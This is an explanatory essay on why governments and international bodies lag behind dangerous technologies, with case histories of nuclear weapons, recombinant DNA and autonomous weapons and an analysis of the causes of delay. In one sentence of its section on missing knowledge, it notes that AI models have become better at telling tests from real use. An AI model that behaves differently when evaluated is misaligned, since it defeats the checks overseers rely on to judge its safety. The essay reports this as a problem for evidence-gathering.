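# Why governments and international bodies lag behind technologies that pose existential risk

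## What it means for governance to lag behind a dangerous technology

Governance lag is the delay between when a technology can first do serious harm and when some institution can manage that harm. Nearly every technology goes through such a period. Cars ran on public roads for years before most governments required drivers to have a licence, and drivers killed people in the meantime. The delay matters more for a few technologies, including nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI, because a late rule may arrive after a loss that nobody can repair.

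### The terms

Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, define an existential risk as one that could end the human species early or permanently destroy most of its potential. An engineered virus that left no survivors would be an example. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of enormous worldwide loss, whether or not people could recover from it. The usual threshold is the death of at least 10% of the world's people, today about 800 million. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that this definition is not settled, as some writers have set the threshold at 10 million deaths and others at a quarter of humanity. The Black Death meets the 10% threshold, but the 1918 influenza does not, since even the highest estimate of its toll is 5.4% of the people then alive. COVID-19 killed around 0.1% of the world's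 people, according to Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, so a global catastrophe by the 10% definition would be at least a hundred times as deadly.

A governance gap is a danger that no institution has the mandate, knowledge or power to manage. For example, countries have a coordinated response to asteroids but nothing comparable for tipping points in the Earth's climate and ecosystems, according to the World Academy of Art and Science's summary of a 2025 report on global risks. The report rates tipping points as the higher risk.

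Governance is reactive when rules follow harm. The international convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents dates from September 1986, five months after the reactor explosion at Chernobyl. Anticipatory governance means looking for possible harms and preparing rules or capacities before those harms occur, as a health ministry does when it stocks vaccine against a strain of bird flu that does not yet spread between people. The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than law and regulation can follow. Stauffer and colleagues call it "pace mismatch" and give an example from 2011, when two research groups separately made strains of H5N1 bird flu that passed more easily between mammals. Scientists and officials then debated heatedly how to govern such work, with the strains already in the laboratory.

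Soft law consists of principles, standards and pledges that guide conduct but that no court can enforce. One example is the Sendai Framework, a plan for reducing disaster risk that United Nations members adopted in 2015. It sets targets for 2030, but states face no penalty for missing them. A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions that deal with the same issue, with none in charge of the others. For biological danger, a treaty bans biological weapons and the World Health Organization handles outbreaks, but neither has authority over the other.

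### Why regulators can usually afford to wait

Much of today's safety law was passed in response to accidents. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress added a requirement in 1962 to prove that a drug works. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created a single federal agency to control the airspace. Investigators still study crashes, and each cause they find can lead to a new rule.

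TechTarget, a trade publication, notes that aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals all work under mandatory safety testing and slow rollout, and that AI has no comparable system. This contrast is common and fair, but it compares a young technology with industries whose safety rules developed over a long time. Drug regulators now require testing before sale because of what happened when their predecessors did not.

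A regulator who waits for an accident before acting learns what the harm is and avoids banning the wrong thing. Beckstead and Ord accept that the record of this approach is good so far. Over 150 years, average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy rose from about 40 to 80, and those figures already reflect the harm from every accident along the way. But learning from accidents works only if the harm is small enough to survive, visible enough to notice, and traceable to a cause, and if there is still a legislature to change the law and an industry to obey it.

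### Harm that leaves nobody to learn

Beckstead and Ord argue, in a chapter for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser, that people cannot rely on trial and error with existential risks. They state this central claim in one sentence, but the full argument needs four premises.

1. Some emerging technologies could, by accident or design, cause an existential catastrophe.
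2. Trial and error requires an error that people survive and can correct, and an existential catastrophe allows neither survival nor correction.
3. The stakes are so large that even a very small probability carries an unacceptable expected cost.
4. The technologies may develop quickly and be hard to control afterwards, since small states or private groups may come to possess them.

The conclusion is that governments should investigate such risks and prepare responses while the threat is still uncertain, even speculative.

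The premise about trial and error is close to true by definition, and critics mostly do not dispute it. It rules out waiting for the catastrophe itself, but not learning from smaller accidents of the same kind or from near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, after which President Kennedy put the odds of a nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

More of the dispute concerns whether technology can cause such a catastrophe at all. Beckstead and Ord first estimate the risk from nature, using the fact that humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping humans out in any given century, the chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2000, or a little under 2%. So the natural risk is probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. We have no comparable record of surviving technological risks, the oldest of which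 is younger than some people now living. Laboratory work does provide some evidence about pathogens. In 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, which is normally harmless to the mice that carry it, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even among mice immune to the original virus.

In 2014, the evidence about the danger from AI was mostly opinion, and it was split. About 20 leading researchers met in 2009 under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the group that looked at long-term outcomes was sceptical about any large-scale loss of control. A 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited researchers in the field drew only 29 replies, and the median respondent put the probability of an "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" outcome at 8%. Beckstead and Ord trusted neither result very far and concluded only that nobody could rule the danger out, which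 was probably right. The 2009 panel was judging a field in which general-purpose AI hardly existed, so its scepticism is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

Another objection is that the catastrophe may build gradually, rather than arrive as the single sudden event that the phrase "first accident" suggests. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how many smaller disruptions from AI could wear down markets, democratic institutions and social trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. In that case, there would be plenty of accidents to learn from before the collapse, but trial and error would still fail because each accident would look tolerable by itself and fall to a different regulator.

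The premise about stakes is the most contested of the four. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, which sounds backwards until one does the sum. Let every century be worth *v*, and let each carry a chance *r* of ending everything. A world that has just made it through the present century can then expect a total value, this century included, of

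*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*.

Removing this century's risk entirely saves that total, *v*/*r*, with probability *r*, so the gain is *v*, the value of one century. The gain is the same however high the risk, because later centuries are just as dangerous and a long future was unlikely anyway. It would be larger if later centuries were much safer than this one, but that needs a separate argument. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* objects more broadly to expected-value reasoning when the probabilities are this uncertain. It also criticises the field for technological determinism, the assumption that a technology will arrive whatever people decide.

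These objections seriously weaken the claim that even a tiny existential risk creates an overriding duty to act because the future at stake is so vast. They weaken the rest of the argument much less, since a 1% chance of killing everyone alive would be reason enough for a government to prepare, even without considering the far future.

A lag in governance does not imply that technology should slow down until the law catches up. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses an economic model to show that standing still is unsafe once any risky technology exists. Growth can lower the danger by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making societies rich enough to want to pay for safety. In the model, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This result applies to technological development as a whole and leaves open whether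 a particular line of research should go slower.

### From an academic argument to a United Nations study

The argument reached the United Nations through its Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which is responsible for the Sendai Framework and had historically dealt with floods, earthquakes and storms. During a review of the framework in 2022 and 2023, the office asked the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit in Geneva, to study technological risk. The resulting UNDRR report, *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), singles out biotechnology and AI and sets out 30 strategies for governing them. Its summary repeats almost word for word the opening claim of Beckstead and Ord's 2014 chapter, that the risks of new technologies have historically been small compared with their benefits. The chapter then mentioned "potential exceptions", whereas the summary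 continues, "That is no longer the case", and adds that the growing pace of change makes it harder for risk governance to keep up.

That is a much firmer position than nine years earlier. The summary also refers to growing evidence that a worst case is increasingly likely, but no one can establish this from experience because no such event has happened. Its more practical point is that existential risk and technological hazards already fall within the scope of the Sendai Framework, so states could start work on them without a new agreement.

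Maxime Stauffer, who then co-led the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, told a United Nations meeting in 2023 that his team had searched the national reports governments submitted to the review and found that almost none mentioned technological risk. According to the institute's record of the meeting, the former OECD foresight official Duncan Cass-Beggs said that no part of government or the UN system was obviously responsible for AI risk, and that the departments most involved with AI were usually trying to promote it. Stauffer and colleagues also surveyed specialists about which of 302 officially listed hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. They settled on ten, and had to add AI from other literature because the list did not seem to cover it.

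Disaster funding shows the same pattern. The United Nations' *Main findings and recommendations of the midterm review* (2023) reports that in 2018 and 2019 only 4.1% of disaster-related development aid went to prevention and preparedness. Those figures mostly concern natural hazards, which every government knows from experience will recur. Governments are probably no more willing to spend on preparing for a disaster without precedent.

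### How worried the specialists are

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of expert concern about AI, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The 272 participants came from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each of 24 kinds of risk, participants who knew the subject spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

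The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies took no further AI-specific measures. They gave the highest estimate, 21.5%, to dangerous capabilities in the AI systems themselves, and put weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. They judged that pragmatic, cost-effective precautions would reduce both to about 12%.

"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democracy and privacy. This threshold is far lower than the one for a global catastrophic risk. COVID-19 exceeded it several times over, and the United Nations estimates direct losses from disasters at over $330 billion in an average recent year. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths have produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.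 The 18 figures cannot be added together, because the outcomes are probably correlated and participants were not asked for the chance that at least one would happen. Some participants had also nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues.

So the survey is good evidence that people who work on AI risk expect serious harm within a few years, but poor evidence about extinction. The experts assigned the highest responsibility for nearly all these risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. They also counted governance failure among the severe risks.

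### What a judge of governance has to find out

Assessing whether a government or international body is up to this task starts with measuring how long after the first credible warning, or the first harm, a working rule arrived. If the delay was long, the next step is to find its cause, because the remedy depends on it. Regulators may understand too little about a technology while it is young and have too little leverage once it is widespread, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Or they may understand it well enough but have no reason to act because, as Beckstead and Ord observe, the costs of regulating these risks fall on regulators and a few industries, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone, including people not yet born.

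Assessing an institution's foresight means checking whether it employs people to look for dangers that have never occurred, and whether anybody with a budget listens to them. Because pathogens and software cross borders, an assessor must also ask whether the international bodies that share responsibility for a danger manage it between them or merely all have it on their agendas. The last questions are which rules could take effect before the harm, and whether people would accept the burdens they impose while the danger is still only a forecast.

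## Measuring the delay between a technology and its rules

Measuring how far governance lags behind a technology requires choosing two dates, one for the start of the delay and one for its end. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes governments as ineffectual at regulating autonomous weapons and synthetic biology in recent decades. A military lawyer could answer that the laws of war covered autonomous weapons from the day they appeared. Both can be right because they use different events to mark the end of the delay.

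The delay can start when someone first demonstrates a capability, when a credible expert first warns about it, or when it first does serious harm. It can end when someone proposes a rule, when governments adopt one, or when an authority starts to enforce it. This gives nine possible measures of the delay for each technology. Even adoption and enforcement can be years apart. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but some duties for high-risk systems will not apply until August 2028.

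### Nuclear weapons

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) counts six years from that letter to the bombing of Hiroshima, and concludes that governments may be too late if they react only when a technology is about to arrive.

Einstein, however, wanted the government to support American research in case Germany built the bomb first. He was not asking anyone to control it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was worried about control, and he raised his fear of a post-war arms race with Churchill in May 1944 and with Roosevelt that August. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates Bohr's proposals to July 1944, a year before the first bomb test. The delay is therefore negative if it is measured from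 the first harm to the first proposal.

An official proposal also came quickly. In March 1946 an American committee recommended an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the work needed to make a bomb. Bernard Baruch, the lead American negotiator, presented a version to the United Nations on 14 June, adding penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, banning nuclear weapons first and checking compliance afterwards. The United States would not give up its bombs without controls, and the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto or its own bomb project. By early 1947 the plan had no prospect of being adopted, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for it to fail.

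President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on 8 December 1953. Eighty-one nations approved its statute in October 1956 (IAEA, 2016), and it took effect the following July. The agency's safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to military use, took longer. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the first facility came under safeguards in 1959, a research reactor in Japan, and the first inspection took place in 1962, at a small reactor in Norway. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, followed in 1968.

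| End of the delay | From Einstein's letter (August 1939) | From Bohr's first warning (May 1944) | From Hiroshima (August 1945) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan presented, June 1946 | 7 years | 2 years | 10 months |
| IAEA statute in force, July 1957 | 18 years | 13 years | 12 years |
| First IAEA inspection, 1962 | 23 years | 18 years | 17 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 29 years | 24 years | 23 years |

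Historians do not dispute these dates, yet the measured delay ranges from ten months to 29 years. The delay also depends on which danger the rule is meant to reduce. The IAEA and the 1968 treaty mainly limit the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. They did not cap the arsenals of states that already had them, and the world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. For someone worried about a war between the superpowers, a better end date is 1972, 33 years after Einstein's letter, when the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

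### Recombinant DNA

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford, Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues put such DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. That summer, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard about the work and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

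The academy turned to a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed one of his own experiments after a colleague objected. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes from animal viruses or resistance to antibiotics they did not already resist. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments likely to be more dangerous, and not to do the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

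A working rule arrived three years after the first experiments, and about three years after the first collective warning. Several things made this possible. Only a small number of laboratories had the skills, and their leaders mostly knew one another, so a letter in a journal could reach nearly everyone who mattered. NIH paid for much of the research and could withdraw funding from a laboratory that broke the guidelines, so nobody had to wait for Congress, which considered bills on the subject in the late 1970s but passed none. The scientists had also asked for restrictions on themselves. Some changed their minds, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but argued at Asilomar for dropping the moratorium. But no established industry had products to defend.

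The organisers also kept the agenda narrow, and a meeting that tried to settle more would surely have taken longer. Asilomar dealt with laboratory accidents. It left out changes to human genes and the deliberate use of the techniques to make weapons, although the Soviet Union was then building up a secret programme to make such weapons. Few people from outside science took part. The guidelines that followed were binding on institutions with NIH money but not on private companies. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded to sell products of the new method, had opened two months before the guidelines came out.

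The delay between first harm and regulation cannot be measured for recombinant DNA research, because the accidents that scientists feared did not happen. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were less dangerous than people had thought. The case is good evidence that rules can come early, but it does not establish that early rules prevented a disaster.

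### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Even the date this technology first appeared is hard to fix. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, notes that states have no agreed definition of these weapons. Landmines act on their own once armed. Loitering munitions, which circle an area until an operator or a sensor finds something to hit, date from the 1980s. Counting from loitering munitions gives a delay of about four decades, but most of today's concern is about newer machines that can pick out targets in far more varied settings.

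The delay is somewhat easier to measure from the first warning. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, became the first UN expert to raise the alarm about autonomous weapons. But the roboticist Noel Sharkey had called for international rules in a 2007 newspaper article, so even this starting date depends on whose warning counts. Governments responded to Heyns quickly. On 15 November 2013, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, agreed to take up the subject, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2013). They held a four-day meeting of experts in May 2014.

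Progress after that was slow. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists two more informal meetings before the members decided in 2016 to set up a formal group of government experts. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, which are soft law. The group met for 20 days in 2021 without adopting a substantive report, and that December the review conference sent the subject back to it. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the Swiss delegation warned at the time that technological progress might overtake the discussions.

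A technology may cause its first harm before rules for it exist. UN investigators wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya's civil war had attacked retreating soldiers in 2020 with drones and other autonomous weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. They said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, as quoted by the American public radio station WRVO (2021). But the Kargu-2 can also be flown manually, and Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said that the attack, "if confirmed", was likely the first killing of its kind. The evidence is uncertain in most such cases because an outsider usually cannot tell from a wrecked vehicle whether a person approved the strike.

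The most recent attempt to agree on rules ended on 21 November 2026. The expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The convention's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva to decide what to do with it. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a rule book. Khaama Press reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that around 100 countries supported binding rules. But the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

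*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a text from about two in the morning on the last night of the talks, under which states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

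Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian were less critical of the Americans. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports them as saying that Russia had stalled on purpose while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States and several of its allies still opposed a binding treaty.

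Thirteen years after Heyns's report, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the delay is at least thirteen years. Statisticians call such an observation censored. When comparing technologies, an average taken only over finished cases leaves out the slowest ones and makes governance look faster than it is. If soft law counts as an end point, the delay was six years, from Heyns's warning to the guiding principles of 2019, which came a year before the attack in Libya.

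### Timing the parts of a delay

A single figure for a whole technology also runs together the time that institutions take to notice a problem and the time they take to act. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes timing these separately. Embodied AI means robots and other machines that combine AI with sensing and movement, and Liu is mostly concerned with their effect on workers. The paper sets out three intervals:

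- Reporting latency is the time before authorities can reliably see where the machines are in use and which tasks they have taken over.
- Institutional response time runs from a verified signal of a problem to the first substantive response.
- Adjustment time runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or jobs to the arrival of help for the people affected.

Liu adds a measure of coverage, the share of deployments that standard reports include. Without it, the other figures can mislead, because a ministry that answers every report within a month looks quick even if those reports cover only a tenth of the robots in use. Current statistics have a similar gap. They give a world average of 177 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, but do not show which tasks the robots took over.

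Liu also suggests tying the response to a threshold that officials set in advance. In Liu's warehouse example, a review might begin when the machines' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while human hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. These numbers are illustrations that Liu has not tested. The paper also does not measure the lag for any real industry, because there is little data on general-purpose robots yet.

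The definition of a substantive response may be the most useful part for judging other technologies. The response has to change an enforceable obligation, open a formal regulatory or competition review, activate a funded programme or deliver material support. Public statements and early consultations do not count, which sensibly prevents a government from ending the measured delay with a press release. But the definition gives odd results for the cases above. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA would not count, even though it stopped experiments. Because a formal review does count, the 2016 decision to set up an expert group on autonomous weapons ended the delay after only three years, on a generous reading. For catastrophic risks, a stricter test of whether the people who could cause the harm have changed what they do seems better.

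To be useful, the signal would also have to come earlier, from a laboratory result or a near miss. Liu's clocks start when deployment has measurable effects, which for an engineered pathogen could mean the first patients.

### Is the pacing problem real?

Some legal scholars think the idea of a race between law and technology is misleading, mainly because existing law applies to a new technology from its first day. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses separates several problems that people lump together as law falling behind. A technology may need a new rule, but it may also leave people unsure how an old rule applies, or make an old rule too broad, too narrow or obsolete. Only some of these problems call for a new statute. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) goes further and argues that general law on injury, contract and crime can already handle most of the problems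 AI brings. Fraud law, for example, still applies when someone uses a faked video to commit the fraud.

Autonomous weapons fit this argument quite well. In 2021, the members of the weapons convention affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, so an attacker must still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. Some delegates in Geneva in 2026 thought this was enough.

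A related objection is that writers on the pacing problem tend to pick famous failures and rarely write about the thousands of products that ordinary liability law handled without trouble. They could also pick the ozone treaty, which governments adopted in 1987, 13 years after chemists first warned about the damage. The three technologies in this section are also famous, so they are not a fair sample.

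The number of new laws is a poor measure of protection. Members of the US Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI in the two years to January 2025, by a count that Dickinson cites, but that number doesn't measure safety. Congress never passed a statute on recombinant DNA, yet it was among the better-governed technologies of its time. Dickinson adds that early statutes can do damage by locking in early designs and protecting large companies that help write the rules.

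Meg Leta Jones's *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018) questions the idea that technology develops on its own and law follows. Law and public money help decide which technologies people build. This correction is fair, and it applies strongly to weapons, because the governments that would have to accept the rules also buy the weapons.

The best-known case for the pacing problem comes from Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, who edited a book on it in 2011. He argues that legislators write rules around the technology of their day, so the rules fit less well as the technology changes, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at updating them. Marchant later wrote that existing agencies "lack the legal authority, expertise, and resources" to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively.

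Dickinson, who quotes that line, agrees that institutions are slow. He describes American agencies as so burdened by procedure that they avoid making rules and let old ones go out of date. But while Marchant sees this slowness as a reason to find other ways of governing, including soft law, Dickinson sees it as a reason to write fewer rules about particular technologies, because nobody will revise them in time.

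The critics are right that law does not always trail technology, as recombinant DNA shows. Supporting Marchant's further claim that the gap is growing would require a sample of technologies from different decades, chosen without regard to how things turned out, with the delay measured the same way for each. Three well-known cases are not such a sample, and they show no clear trend.

The argument that existing law already covers new technologies is much weaker for the largest dangers. General law mostly works after an injury, when a victim sues or a prosecutor brings charges, and it requires a court, a victim and a defendant who can pay. No ordinary lawsuit could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a nuclear bomb. Even where the law clearly applies, people may be unable to follow it. The Red Cross has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which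 makes it difficult to comply with the rules that protect civilians (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

For a technology that could cause an existential catastrophe, the delay should therefore be measured from the first credible warning to the first enforced restraint on the people who could cause the harm. Measuring from the harm itself is useless here, and a proposal protects nobody until it is enforced. It is fairer to date the warning by what most specialists would have accepted at the time, because in hindsight it is easy to remember the experts who turned out to be right and forget the false alarms. Voluntary restraint should count only where there is evidence that people kept to it, as they did in 1974.

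By these measures, recombinant DNA took about three years, or one if the moratorium counts. Nuclear technology took 23 years from Einstein's letter to the first international inspection, which did nothing about existing arsenals. Autonomous weapons have taken 13 years so far. We cannot tell from these figures whether officials were slow to understand the danger or did not want the rule. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out in Geneva that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, and the United States had proposed spending five years just on agreeing the mandate.

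## Finding the cause of a delay

Two governments may each take ten years to regulate the same technology, one because its officials cannot tell whether it is dangerous, the other because its officials fear that restricting it would help a rival. More research could help the first government, but it would do little for the second, whose officials already accept the danger and worry more about the rival.

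The usual explanations for a delay are missing knowledge, weak incentives, inattention, rivalry, regulators' dependence on the companies they oversee, and slow procedure. Most long delays have more than one of these causes, but an observer can often tell them apart because each leads to different behaviour.

### Missing knowledge

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma for governments that is now named after him. Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the harm is plain, people have built factories, jobs and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and he favoured rules that officials could revise as evidence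 came in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) also suggests working out early what futures a technology might bring, and some governments have foresight offices for this purpose.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that some of the first attempts to regulate cyberspace went too far.

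Evidence about AI is scarce partly for technical reasons. Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict what a system will do in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. The period when a model is easy to control can also be very short, because once a developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, after which nobody can recall them.

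Neither dilemma explains why the knowledge is missing. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) makes this objection to Collingridge and argues that people in different roles each hold part of the relevant knowledge but never combine it. In other cases, nobody has done the experiment yet, or a company has done it and kept the result to itself. Public research helps most when nobody has done the experiment.

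If ignorance is causing the delay, specialists should disagree about the danger, and the rules should change as the evidence changes. This happened with recombinant DNA, where the National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines as the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared. If most specialists agreed about the danger years ago and there is still no rule, the delay has another cause. Officials who ask for more evidence should be able to name a finding that would change their minds. If they cannot, they may be using the request to put off a decision.

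### Weak incentives

Protection against a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose a country bears the whole cost *C* of a preventive measure, and its own people receive a share *s* of the worldwide benefit *B*. A government that counts only its own people's gains will pay if

*sB* > *C*, or equivalently *B*/*C* > 1/*s*.

A country that pays the full cost of a measure but receives only 5% of the benefits will gain from it only if the total benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The world gains whenever the benefits exceed the cost, so the country will not act alone on measures with a benefit-to-cost ratio between 1 and 20, even though they are worth doing.

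Suppose a disease-monitoring network would cost $1 billion and prevent an expected $10 billion in losses, spread equally across twenty countries. A country acting alone would pay $1 billion to save itself $500 million, so it declines. If all twenty split the bill equally, each would pay $50 million and save $500 million. But each would do better still if the other nineteen paid, and if enough of them hold out for that, nobody builds the network. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, describe this temptation to do little and hope that others will do the rest.

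The threshold depends on a country's size. It is 4 for a country that receives a quarter of the benefit and 200 for one that receives 0.5%, so large countries should be the first to pay. It also rises if governments ignore future generations. If half of the benefit goes to them, a country with a 5% share will wait until the ratio reaches 40.

Free riding is a weaker explanation for delay when the danger is very large, because one country's share of the benefit can be enough to justify acting. A country with 5% of the world's people has about 400 million inhabitants, so a measure that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save an expected 400 of them. US agencies value a life saved at somewhat more than $10 million. At that rate, the country should be willing to pay at least $4 billion for the measure, even counting only the benefit to its own citizens. Free riding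 by other countries therefore doesn't explain why a government would refuse to spend a few million dollars on it.

Elections may be part of the reason. Politicians face voters every few years, but many of these risks could take decades to arrive, as Recchia and Belfield point out. The best-known evidence about what voters reward comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes for American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with itself in other elections and removed national swings, so that a county's frequent floods or strong party loyalties would not distort the result.

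Disaster relief spending won votes. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no measurable effect on votes, yet it was the better investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, was followed by about $49.4 million less damage in the next four-year cycle, or $7.37 per dollar. Counting later years as well, Healy and Malhotra put the return at about $15 per dollar. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

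Voters rewarded disaster relief only when it arrived as direct payments to individuals. Relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris had no measurable effect on their votes. The paper's title describes voters as short-sighted, but its tests did not support short memory as the cause. If voters had short memories, relief paid in the final year before an election should have counted for more than relief over three years, and it did not. The tests also did not support confusion about which president deserved the credit. In that case, voters should have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, and they did not.

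In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the conclusion that voters do not want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, and warned them that more spending might mean higher taxes. In 2021, 69% preferred prevention to relief, and 20% preferred relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. The preference held when respondents were given a list of arguments for relief. State and local ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other measures.

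Healy and Malhotra measured votes while Gilens and colleagues measured opinions, so both may be right. People can want flood defences without knowing who paid for them, because a levee that holds rarely makes the news. Officials also seem to misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research which found that legislators typically think people care more about relief. If so, politicians who want to spend on prevention need to publicise that spending more than they need to persuade voters to support it. The surveys did not use a random sample, and respondents who say they would accept a tax rise do not have to pay it. Both studies also concern dangers that Americans have lived through, so they are weak evidence about an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster.

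When incentives cause a delay, governments tend to praise a measure but not fund it. Their support should grow if others offer to share the cost.

### Attention

Some rules are missing because nobody in office has thought about them. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that rare catastrophes are especially easy to neglect. His title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people exhaust a shared resource such as a fishery because each gains by taking more. Fishing communities can learn to set quotas as they see their catches fall, but people have no such chance to learn from a rare catastrophe.

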